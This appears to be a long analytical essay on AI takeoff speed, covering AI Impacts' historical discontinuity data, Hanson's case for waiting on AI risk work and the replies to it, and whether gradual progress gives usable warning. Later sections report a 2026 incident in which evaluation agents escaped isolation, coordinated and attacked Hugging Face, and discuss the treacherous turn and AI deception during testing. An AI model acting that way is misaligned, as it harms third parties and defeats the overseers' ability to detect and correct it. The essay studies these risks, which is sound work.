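She gave two main reasons for the change. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but people later suggested better ones and her group came across others by chance. The more systematic method also picked up jumps that nobody would notice by eye, though most of these were the unclear ones.

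By finding more jumps, the new count weakened some of AI Impacts' own replies from 2018. For instance, AI Impacts had partly answered the argument from uneven skills by saying that if such unevenness caused large jumps, there should be more of them. The impression that jumps were rare seems to have lasted anyway. One reader who went back to the 2020 results a couple of years later was surprised at the number of jumps, having remembered the finding as "discontinuities barely happen at all".

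### The ten events

The sizes below are mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, last updated substantially in April 2020.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
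| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
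| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Four of the ten jumps were in how fast something could cross the Atlantic. AI Impacts would probably have found fewer if it had picked other measures, which is one reason not to put too much weight on the total.

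Most of the events also improved one feature of a product, often at the expense of others. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but nobody filled its holds, and it lost money for years until its owners sold it to lay cables. Germany's Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, sending shells some 25 miles up, but they were small and could hit only targets the size of a city. Grace suggested that such a gun might have been possible for some time before anybody had a reason to want one. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

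This pattern holds in the wider data. The 16 measures that Grace classed as features of products averaged 4.6 jumps each, including small and unclear ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The three measures closest to overall value for money had none, although they were also the hardest to measure. AI Impacts estimated that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or $111,000 including development, in 2014 dollars. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. That figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, so it understates the cost of conventional bombs, but the comparison gives no sign that nuclear weapons were at first cheaper for their explosive power.

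This gives some support to Christiano's argument, which was about how useful AI is overall and not about any single ability. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that measures people care about might move smoothly because people search hard for improvements and there are plenty of small ones to find. But three measures are too few to support a rule.

Jumps also tended to go with a change in the pace of progress. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the trends had at some point sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconducting temperatures had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and AI Impacts put the rate from 1986 onwards at 5.7. If the pattern is real, a jump is a warning that more fast progress is likely. Grace called it a quick observation that needed checking, and the list has exceptions. Nobody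 built anything taller than the pyramids for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Progress in superconductors also slowed again. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* notes that the record at ordinary pressure, about 133 degrees above absolute zero, stood for more than thirty years.

### How often jumps happen

Grace's post gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end, and the project's main page also gives 38. Twelve of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, which is 32% of either total.

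The chance of a large, robust jump in any particular year was much lower, averaging 0.1% per trend. AI Impacts also gives a rate of about 0.02%, found by pooling the years of all the trends. This rate is lower mainly because a few trends include thousands of ancient years with poor data and few recorded events.

Yet large, robust jumps supplied 14% of the progress in an average trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one. Jumps with a 0.1% annual chance of occurring can supply that much because a single jump can contain more progress than the centuries before it.

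The choice between these figures makes a big difference for AGI. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large jump in any given decade is about 1%. But the takeoff debate is usually about whether AI will reach human level through a jump, whatever the year, and the 14% figure is closer to that. Counting by years would also understate the risk if AI changes as much in a decade as most technologies do in a century.

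All of these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It described its results as a "loose upper bound" on how often they occur in similar trends, though it studied some trends over short periods and so may have missed a few jumps. Nuño Sempere, who had separately checked some of the historical cases, later tried to correct for the way AI Impacts chose its cases. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took fifty technologies that he considered a roughly random sample and found big jumps in between 4 and 12 of them, or 8% to 24%. For technologies that had jumped at all, he put the chance of a big jump at about 1% a year. Multiplying the two gives between 0.08% and 0.24% a year for a technology picked at random, which is close to AI Impacts' 0.1%. The agreement may be partly luck, since he and AI Impacts defined a big jump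 differently.

A commenter accepted 24% as a reasonable chance that a field will see a big jump at some point in its history but thought the figure for AI should be much lower. The dispute is about a jump around human-level ability, and someone could accept the 24% and still consistently put the chance of that jump at 5%. The commenter added that people had worked on AI for sixty years and had probably found most of the easy gains. Christiano made the same argument, which depends on whether anything important is still missing.

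### The *Great Eastern* and other weak points

AI Impacts didn't have a full record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. The ship was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the warships' growth had been closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, here in the late 1860s. Measured against a hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and every jump of more than ten years in the warship data disappears.

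A jump on that curve could hardly have been much larger, because the curve predicted ships of unlimited size after only about that many years. That prediction was wrong, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere got another figure by measuring how long the *Great Eastern* held the record for length. He noted that no ship surpassed it until 1899, 41 years after its construction. Nobody could have known in 1858 how long the record would stand, whereas AI Impacts compared each record with the trend before it. Depending on the method, the ship was about 12, 41 or 400 years ahead of its time.

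He found the same problem with the fastest trip around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 took 108 minutes, which was one year ahead of a straight-line trend in travel time and 27.5 years ahead of an exponential one. The straight line would soon have predicted negative travel times, so the exponential trend is more sensible, but a rule of thumb won't always make the choice so easy.

Grace was fairly open about these weaknesses. She expected many details to change with more effort, but she would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

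The sample contains only two AI trends. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. The other is the error rate in the ImageNet image-labelling contest, where the 2012 winner, the neural network AlexNet, was a few years ahead of a trend only two years long. If AI trends had the same 32% chance of a large jump as the others, there would be a nearly even chance that neither of the two showed one. They are therefore very weak evidence about whether AI progress is unusually smooth.

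Years of progress are also an awkward unit for a fast-moving field. Nuclear weapons were about 2,250 times as effective as the best earlier explosives, which counts as thousands of years of progress because explosives had barely been improving. If a measure of AI ability had been doubling every four months, a sudden 2,250-fold leap would equal less than four years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to record it as a jump. To reach the ten-year threshold, the measure would have to rise about a billionfold in one step. AI could therefore make a leap that left everybody unprepared without ever having a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

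### A jump is not always a surprise

AI Impacts' statistics show how far each record departed from earlier records on the same measure. They don't show whether people at the time expected it, which is what matters for warning. Someone tracking a different measure may expect a large jump years ahead, and even a modest jump may astonish someone who trusts the wrong theory.

The intercontinental ballistic missile was probably foreseeable. Its engines run only at the start of the flight, after which it coasts like a thrown stone. If it leaves the ground at 45 degrees, and we ignore the air and the curve of the Earth, it travels a distance of:

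Range = *v*² / *g*

Here *v* is the missile's launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To cross 1,600 miles of ocean, the missile must launch at about 5 kilometres a second, which gives it a ground speed of about 6,900 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* lists the previous record for carrying a payload across the Atlantic as 288 knots, set by a Lockheed Constellation aeroplane in 1945. Any ballistic missile that could make the crossing would therefore fly at least about 24 times as fast as the record. The first ones probably flew at around 10,000 knots.

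People could also have foreseen the jump from earlier rockets that were too weak to cross the Atlantic. Range depends on the square of speed, so a missile that could travel only a quarter of the distance would already fly at half the necessary speed, or about twelve times as fast as the aeroplane. In 1944 a German V-2 rocket climbed to 174,600 metres, which takes a speed of more than 3,000 knots, but it set no Atlantic record because it lacked the range to cross. Grace concluded that anyone who noticed rockets improving faster than aircraft could plausibly have forecast a sudden rise in weapons delivery speed once rockets had the range.

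The first non-stop transatlantic flight followed the same pattern. In 1903 the Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean then, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships. But aeroplanes lacked the range to cross non-stop until 1919, and by then they were fast enough to do it at about four times the speed of the best liner. Crossing in stages was much slower, and the first such flight, a few weeks earlier, took more than ten days.

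These two cases are close to the argument from uneven skills, in which an AI gets steadily better at most things while one weakness keeps it from doing the whole job. An observer who follows only the finished job sees no progress until a sudden leap, while one who tracks each skill separately can estimate how good the system will be when the last weakness disappears, and perhaps roughly when that will be. This requires knowing which weakness is holding the system back, which was obvious for aeroplanes but is much less obvious for AI.

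Sempere thought that nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating the speed of ships. Grace's claim is compatible with this because she had in mind somebody watching rockets, and she agreed that the record everyone was following would have been no help.

Superconductors are the opposite case. A superconductor conducts electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists identified the first one, mercury, in 1911, and it had to be within about four degrees of absolute zero. The record temperature rose slowly over the next 75 years but stayed less than 30 degrees above absolute zero. An established theory from 1957, which later won its inventors a Nobel Prize, seemed to show that about 30 degrees was the limit, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

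In 1986 two researchers found superconductivity at 35 kelvin in a ceramic, a kind of material few people had thought promising. The following year YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a related ceramic, reached 93 kelvin. At the previous rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, the rise from 35 to 93 would have taken about 141 years.

Before 1986, neither the trend nor the theory gave any reason to expect this. The only warning was the 35-degree ceramic. Its temperature was only about 26 years ahead of an uneven trend, so AI Impacts didn't count it as a robust jump. But it broke the supposed ceiling, which gave anyone who knew the theory about a year's notice of what came next. Grace wondered whether there was a good reason the least surprising of these ceramics came first. She guessed that there were many unsurprising ones, and that people remember only those discovered before the more exciting ones.

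Nuclear weapons lie somewhere in between. A few years before 1945, most physicists thought them impossible. From about 1939 most came to believe they were plausible, and the United States soon spent roughly 1% of a year's national income on building them. In AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace asked whether the money might have been spent because people already saw the jump coming. If so, experts had around six years' warning of the largest jump on the list. The public had almost none, since the project was secret, and a longer record of explosives would not have helped them predict the jump.

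A commenter on Sempere's post added that if a tiny group of researchers watches a number rise over several years, the graph may look continuous afterwards, but that doesn't help people who weren't watching. The commenter suggested asking whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to Tokugawa Japan or to the Aztecs. Sempere replied with the example of radar, which went through several versions during the Second World War but improved so fast that he still counted it as a jump. Germany's submarines became much less effective after the Allies deployed it.

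Progress can also surprise people without a jump. For decades the land speed record rose by about 1.8 miles an hour each year. Around the arrival of jet-powered cars, it began rising by 164 miles an hour a year, about ninety times as fast. AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the record's whole history, because the new records came so close together that none was far ahead of the average. Anyone who planned around the old rate would still have been badly wrong within a year. A search for jumps will miss this kind of continuous but very fast change, which Alexander compared to the face of Everest.

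AI Impacts followed up the project with Korzekwa (2022), *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, which looked for regularities in how new technologies arrive but did not rigorously check how widely they hold. Korzekwa found that the first version of a technology almost always has very little practical value, that it then improves very quickly, and that lesser-known advances come before many famous ones. If AI follows this pattern, a weak version of each dangerous ability should appear before the dangerous one, though perhaps not long before.

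One reader of the post on LessWrong considered whether AI might be more like tall buildings and big ships than like lasers or nuclear weapons, because it might consist mostly of scaled-up versions of things that already exist. Building height had tracked the underlying technology very badly. For long periods people could have built much taller than they did, and the record jumped when somebody decided to build higher. The reader doubted that AI would follow this pattern because the abilities people fear are far more valuable than height, so companies have a strong reason to use them as soon as they can. But penicillin was valuable too, and by the reader's account it went unused for about a decade.

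## Act now or wait for signs: what followed from each view

In August 2017 Hanson, who doubted that a foom would happen, argued in a blog post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, that anyone who found one unlikely should put a much lower value on working on AI risk now. AI risk had become "something of an industry", he wrote, and many people thought that working on it was among the most useful things anybody could do. As far as he could tell, the best reason for society to worry so early was still the old foom scenario, in which one small project overpowers the world within hours to months. The only other reason he allowed was a wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one, which he thought very hard and not obviously worth doing.

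### Why Hanson would wait

The argument Hanson developed between 2016 and 2019 has four premises:

1. People who tackle a problem later know more about it, and they have more money to spend if others have saved in the meantime.
2. Without a foom, AI will cause small problems before large ones, and ordinary institutions will contain them.
3. Once people see the problems, they will have enough time to solve them.
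4. A foom is very unlikely.

Large efforts should therefore wait, while a few people keep watch.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), notes from a foundation that was investigating AI risk, covers the last premise. Open Philanthropy thought it possible that a few more advances on the scale of deep learning would be nearly enough for human-level AI. Hanson doubted this because, as he had argued in his 2014 reply to Bostrom, he saw intelligence as a large collection of modules. He also argued that for most of history rivals have copied new inventions or traded for them, which he said was why Europe gained no decisive advantage from the Industrial Revolution. He thought an AI could escape this pattern only if it needed nothing from anybody. The European example is weak, given the earlier conquests that Kokotajlo pointed to.

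To support the claim that institutions would cope, Hanson compared AIs to organisations. Firms and nations are more powerful than any individual, and in a sense smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. Outsiders don't need to inspect how a firm controls its managers, because the owners lose most if control fails. Hanson expected the same of AI. The comparison works only if each AI remains a small part of the world, as each firm does.

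In September 2019, AI Impacts asked Hanson about "field building", which means training researchers long before anyone needs them. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought it made sense to build a field only shortly before its use. Engineers do plan for accidents that never happen, but they work from the design of a particular nuclear plant and check what follows if a given pipe bursts or strut breaks.

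Hanson's concern about early alarm went beyond the money spent. He feared it would make people slow to believe warnings about AI when the time for them finally came. He expected this to happen with space colonisation, because enthusiasts had been saying for fifty years that its time had come. He would have preferred a hundred experts without the hundred thousand fans.

### What he would watch for

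Hanson told AI Impacts he was "mostly skeptical" that people would have to prepare for big AI problems before seeing any concrete evidence of them. He mentioned several kinds of evidence:

- **Small, frequent failures.** Car crashes are local and kill few people at a time, so people could wait to see some before working out how to prevent them. He expected most AI problems to be like this.
- **Expert judgment.** Experienced researchers could keep a list of the hard parts of each problem and say which ones AI can handle. A tracking system built on such lists could tell everybody when to start.
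- **Jobs.** O*NET, a database of about 800 American occupations, includes ratings of how automated each one is, from one to five. Hanson found that the pattern had hardly changed in twenty years and that automation had almost no effect on wages or employment. A break in that trend would show that AI was starting to matter in the labour market.
- **A much better design.** If a new architecture made one system 10 or 100 times better than its rivals, he would take a foom more seriously. He suspected the usual difference was closer to 10%.

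He thought ten people might be enough to think about future AI problems in the abstract, and a hundred probably would be.

In 2019 he believed these signs were a long way off. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Researchers usually estimated forty or fifty years, but he distrusted that figure because they gave roughly twice as long when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He reasoned that if computers could do everything more cheaply, people should lose their jobs at about the same time.

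### Finish first, or start first

Hanson conceded that a foom would reverse his advice. If a powerful AI appeared in one place, all at once and already beyond anyone's influence, people could affect it only beforehand, and since nobody knows the date, they would have to start immediately. He called this argument "perfectly plausible" for anyone who accepted the scenario. The safety work would also have to be finished before the first sign of danger, and the people doing it would get no practice on a dangerous system that they could still switch off.

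Christiano expected signs but still wanted to start work before they appeared. He thought the obvious part of the transition would last only a few years, and that people who began then might handle it badly. Asya Bergal of AI Impacts described one of his ideas to Hanson, which was to use a combination of AIs to check that a slightly smarter AI is safe, then use that one to check the next, and so on. The method might work even if nobody understood how the systems worked internally, so researchers could begin developing it on existing neural networks.

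Hanson replied that he would have no objection to this strategy if broad human-level AI was likely to come from current techniques within twenty years, but he didn't think it was. Christiano had given a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. Both doubted a foom, but they gave opposite advice, mostly because they expected AGI at different times.

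### What a saved dollar is worth

The chance of a foom and the date of AGI both affect whether it makes sense to wait. One commenter in a 2019 LessWrong discussion considered a case where foom and no foom are equally likely, but no foom would bring ten times as much funding once the signs appear. The commenter suggested that today's money should then go towards preparing for a foom, and that "more reluctant funds" could deal with the no-foom case later.

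A rough model extends this to other odds. Suppose an extra dollar does less good in proportion to how much others spend, and that dollars saved for a foom are worthless because it comes without notice. Let *p* be the chance of a foom. Let *m* be how many times more good a saved dollar does in a gradual takeoff than one spent today, after it has earned interest and people have learned more. Waiting is then the better choice when:

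*m* > 1 + 10*p* / (1 − *p*)

| Chance of a foom | Waiting is better if a saved dollar does more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times as much good |
| 10% | 2.1 times as much good |
| 50% | 11 times as much good |

In 2008 Hanson put his own chance below the top row and guessed that Yudkowsky's was above the middle one. At 3% interest, a dollar grows 1.8-fold in twenty years and about 19-fold in a century. With a century to go, interest alone justifies waiting in all three rows. With twenty years, it justifies waiting only in the top row, and in the 10% row the case depends on how much people learn in the meantime. Hanson's advice therefore depended a good deal on his distant date, though he presented it mainly as a conclusion about foom.

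### Wei Dai's reasons for urgency

The discussion took place under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a post by Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong. Dai drafted it in August 2017 in reply to Hanson and published it in 2019. It gives four reasons for urgency that don't depend on a foom.

| Dai's reason | What Hanson had assumed |
|---|---|
| Property rights may collapse once AIs are far more capable than people, even if many AIs share the gains | Law and competition will contain problems in a gradual takeoff |
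| Safe AIs will probably cost more to design and run, so if unsafe ones come first, safe ones may never catch up | People can fix the problem once real systems exist |
| AIs may take over the economy slowly by their own clock but quickly by ours | People will have enough time |
| Superintelligent AIs may soon follow human-level ones and could manipulate what people believe and value | People will have enough time, and will understand the problem better later |

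None of the four denies that signs will appear. Dai's last reason even assumes that AIs have reached human level and that everyone can see that giving them the right values is hard. He objects that the signs may arrive when unsafe systems already dominate the market, or when only a few years remain.

He also argued in the comments that the safest approaches seemed to need answers to hard philosophical questions, which might take a century even if people started at once. Waiting for "a clear 10-year warning" before starting would therefore be "pretty hopeless". Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected useful work to come from studying actual systems.

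The two also disagreed about whether money can replace time. Hanson thought that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, so a large late push could achieve as much as a small early one. Dai replied that AI safety was short of talented people, and that keeping a researcher out of the field today doesn't create more researchers later. A commenter guessed from software projects that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, ten people working for ten years achieve more than a thousand people working for two. But if the problem needs a single breakthrough, as public-key encryption did, many small teams working independently might find it sooner, and a late push would work better.

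Hanson's strongest reply was that most researchers want more money for their own field, so the public can't take their requests for it at face value. Dai pointed out that Christiano was spending his own money on other people's safety research. Hanson then asked for a good argument that AGI was coming soon enough to justify a lot of effort. Dai admitted that he didn't know of one, and said that people mostly relied on intuition and surveys.

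### Would ordinary testing catch it?

Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, questioned the need to work on AI risk now and asked what he was missing. If AI developed like energy or transport, many suppliers would sell similar systems that improved gradually, and people would deal with most problems as they arose. A taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm might stop obeying the investors, but human managers sometimes do that too, and he saw no reason to fear an AI coup more. He was puzzled that so many experts rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenario but still thought the work urgent.

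A reader in the LessWrong thread *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* complained that Hanson had given his own argument for safety without engaging with the arguments for risk. Christiano and others feared AI coups even though they expected smooth progress, and the reader wanted Hanson to say which of their premises was false. Hanson had tried to answer Christiano's argument in the 2019 interview. He took Christiano to be saying that smarter agents are harder to control, and replied that economists who study agents had found no such effect. Christiano answered that this wasn't his argument, which left Hanson "baffled".

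The spread of ChatGPT prompted Hanson to return to the subject in early 2023. In *AI Risk Again*, he predicted that the transition to a faster economy would last roughly a decade, which he considered "plenty of time" for the standard testing of large computer systems to reveal AIs whose goals differed from their owners'. He based this figure on the lengths of earlier economic transitions, and it was longer than the "few years at most" he had allowed in 2008. But the decade covers only the first transition, and he added that another, to an even faster economy, might plausibly follow within a year or two. If the serious problems arise in that later stage, testers would have a fifth of the time or less to find them.

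The reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to any use of past economic transitions to estimate the speed of AI takeoff. It gives the example of asking whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill all of humanity. People would answer by working out what the explosion would do, and nobody would argue that the damage must unfold over years because economic transitions usually have. Hanson answered in the comments that his critic had offered no other way to estimate the speed.

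He also accused the critic of circular reasoning. An AI becomes much smarter than its rivals only after a foom, so its intelligence can't explain why the owners missed the early growth. This is a good point, but another commenter gave an explanation that didn't need a clever AI. In 2023, laboratories had no agreed way to measure a model's dangerous qualities, and nothing to stop a training run automatically if a measurement went too high. Even if an alarm did stop a run, the managers might look at an impressive and apparently well-behaved model and decide to continue.

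Hanson replied that businesses watch their revenue closely, and that a firm would investigate quickly if its customers started leaving. The commenter didn't expect a dangerous AI to cost its owner any customers before it tried to take over. Hanson was thinking of faults that lose revenue, such as a taxi AI forgetting its passengers, while the commenter was thinking of an AI that hides its aims and so looks like a good product. Hanson had listed hidden intentions among the things that would defeat ordinary testing, but he gave them a very low probability.

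A commenter on another LessWrong post, *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, noticed that Hanson's decade was being used in place of a different length of time, the one between when faults in an AI's goals become obvious and when people can no longer control AI. That period could be much shorter than the whole transition. In a ten-year transition, testers would have only two years if the faults became obvious in the sixth year and people lost control in the eighth.

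Some later evidence about ordinary technology supports Hanson on speed but weakens his case on testing. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that most software used for serious predictions about people, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, still relies on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One major reason is that testers struggle to anticipate every situation a complex model will meet. This caution slows the spread of AI where institutions insist on it, but it reflects doubts about the testing that Hanson was relying on.

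### The signs by 2026

Hanson's position had changed little by July 2024, when he debated Liron Shapira, an AI-risk advocate who shares most of Yudkowsky's views. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira reported his own estimate of the chance of doom as around 50% and Hanson's as below 1%. A commenter on Shapira's later write-up, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, found little assurance in Hanson's view if it amounted to "let it into the wild, then deal with it". Another commenter doubted that nuclear safety was a model of success and attributed the world's survival so far partly to luck.

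Small failures, the sign Hanson described most fully, have since occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody died, and OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). So far this is much like Hanson's car crashes. Shapira discussed further incidents that autumn in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, under the heading "The Break-Ins Keep Coming".

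The incident fits his confidence in testing less well. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not work out until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test.

Hanson reassured readers in 2023 that chatbots were nothing like the systems that worried people, which would be self-improving, broadly capable agents with hidden intentions. Companies now sell agents. On hidden intentions, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) lists early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (an AI's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether somebody is testing it) in some leading models. The evidence for self-improvement is less clear, and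 a segment of the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) is headed "AI starts to build itself… maybe".

Expert opinion has changed too often to work as the alarm Hanson had in mind. The careers advice group 80,000 Hours, which made the episode, recorded a video explaining why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, but the mood had reversed by the time the video came out. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. The episode also gives four reasons why AGI may still be far off. A tracking system that relied on such judgments could have led people to stand down and then hurry within a few months.

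The economic signs are missing or weak. World growth is still about 3%, and in *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, a conversation from autumn 2026, Shapira and the journalist Robert Wright were still trying to explain a "missing productivity boost". No single design has pulled 10 or 100 times ahead of its rivals either, which supports Hanson's doubts about lumpiness. But he had expected AI's abilities to grow no faster than customers could use them, so that trouble and economic impact would grow together, and instead the trouble has come first.

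Some people in the industry have also lost faith in fixing problems as they appear. According to a report linked in Shapira's notes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers can no longer just patch all the bugs. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he used to think alignment, meaning getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, would "just fall out" as models grew, but no longer does. The economist Noah Smith was closer to Hanson's view on one point. *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira's 2026 interview with Smith, covers his much higher estimate of the probability of doom, but also why incidents of rogue AI should lower it.

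Yudkowsky's side still gives the same advice but now expects the danger sooner. MIRI's *The Problem* warns that AI more capable than any human might be only a year or two away, and predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds it this decade. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reviewing the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote that they had seen further ahead than he had and that "the least I can do is update" (Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

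Hanson's rule in 2023 was to "work harder on controls when we better see concrete serious control problems to manage". Hundreds of agents attacking another company without their owner's knowledge is a control problem by most standards, so under his rule even people who still put the chance of a foom below 1% should now work harder on controls. They could start from what others had built in the meantime. In 2023 the commenter who complained that laboratories couldn't measure danger mentioned that ARC Evals, part of a research centre Christiano had founded, was trying to. ARC Evals later became METR, which published its report on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the break-in. Hanson might answer that his hundred watchers could have included such a group.

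## Whether gradual progress guarantees usable warning

Hanson's advice to wait for concrete problems works only if the problems turn up while people can still do something about them. Christiano's hope that policymakers would have time to respond depends on the same thing. The reasoning from gradual progress to usable warning has five premises:

1. AI progress is continuous.
2. Weaker AI systems show milder forms of the dangers that stronger ones will pose.
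3. People watching the weaker systems can recognise those dangers.
4. People with the power to act accept what they see.
5. Enough time remains for them to respond.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about a third. At 90% each, it would be 59%. The real odds may be better because the premises are linked. For example, one shocking incident can convince both testers and ministers. But evidence for a gradual takeoff mostly supports the premise about continuity, and the other four need separate evidence.

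Continuity held up fairly well to 2026, since measured abilities rose over a series of releases without a clear leap. This is not certain to last, because AI Impacts found a large jump in about a third of the trends it studied. If it does, warning still depends on the next two premises, which both hold for guns. The first guns were worse than crossbows. The arquebus, common by the fifteenth century, did more damage but was slower and less accurate, and muskets and rifles followed. An army that had faced arquebuses knew roughly what to fear from rifles. But Bostrom thought that a weak AI, unlike an early gun, might behave well so that people would let it become more powerful.

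### The treacherous turn

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a weak AI cooperates more as it gets smarter, then attacks without provocation once it is strong enough to remake the world to suit its final goals. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons why an AI might behave this way. The AI gains from trading with others until it can get more by other means. It also benefits from looking friendly until it can stop its operators from switching it off or changing its goals.

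This requires the AI to understand its situation and care about what happens later. It doesn't require a fast takeoff, because the AI could in principle wait for years.

Bostrom thought people would misread the record of such an AI because "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". A driverless car that understands the road better has fewer crashes. Someone who plotted accidents against ability for ten years might get a smooth, falling line, and would naturally extend it. Even if ability improved continuously, they could wrongly predict that further gains would make the AI safer.

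An AI might behave well for years without hiding anything. One reader of this debate imagined an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. Until it is far more capable than people, it has no practical way to replace them with something that smiles more, so it makes them happy and doesn't consider replacing them. Another reader thought the AI would more likely have already considered it and judged the chance of success too low. Testers would see the same helpful behaviour in both cases, but in the first they would have no deception to catch.

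### Would a clumsy liar get caught?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted much of Bostrom's case but doubted the treacherous turn. According to *Treacherous Turn*, he argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, so an AI with bad values would give itself away before it learned to hide them. People in the debate called this outcome the "sordid stumble". Goertzel also thought that developers could experiment on AIs below human level to find out when treacherous turns tend to happen.

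The disagreement is largely about how long an AI spends with a motive to deceive people but without the skill to do it well. Suppose a laboratory checks 100,000 tasks, and its AI tries to deceive somebody in 100 of them. If the testers catch one attempt in ten, they will see about ten. If a later version tries just as often but is so skilful that they catch only one attempt in 10,000, they will almost certainly see none, just as they would if it had become honest.

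A gradual takeoff probably lengthens the period in which testers catch one attempt in ten. That is an advantage, but it doesn't help them interpret a later run of clean results. Developers could also shorten the period by accident if they train a model to stop telling the lies they catch and it learns which lies go unnoticed.

Goertzel was at least right that clumsy behaviour would appear. After the Hugging Face attack, Bengio said that controlled tests had for months shown AI agents willing to cheat and deceive, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. These early signs are some evidence against the idea that every AI with bad aims will hide them perfectly from the start, but weaker evidence that testers will still detect such aims in a much more capable system.

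### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's 2017 fire alarm essay was mainly about whether people would accept a warning. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. A student who was alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

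If three students had each responded independently, with the same 75% chance as a student alone, somebody would have responded in more than 98% of the groups. Somebody responded in only three of the eight groups, or 37.5%, which is what we would expect if each student's chance of responding had fallen to about 15%. That is close to the figure for students sitting with the actors. Eight groups are a small sample, but the gap is very large.

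Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to seem calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. He thought a fire alarm mainly solves this social problem. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he couldn't remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a fire. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

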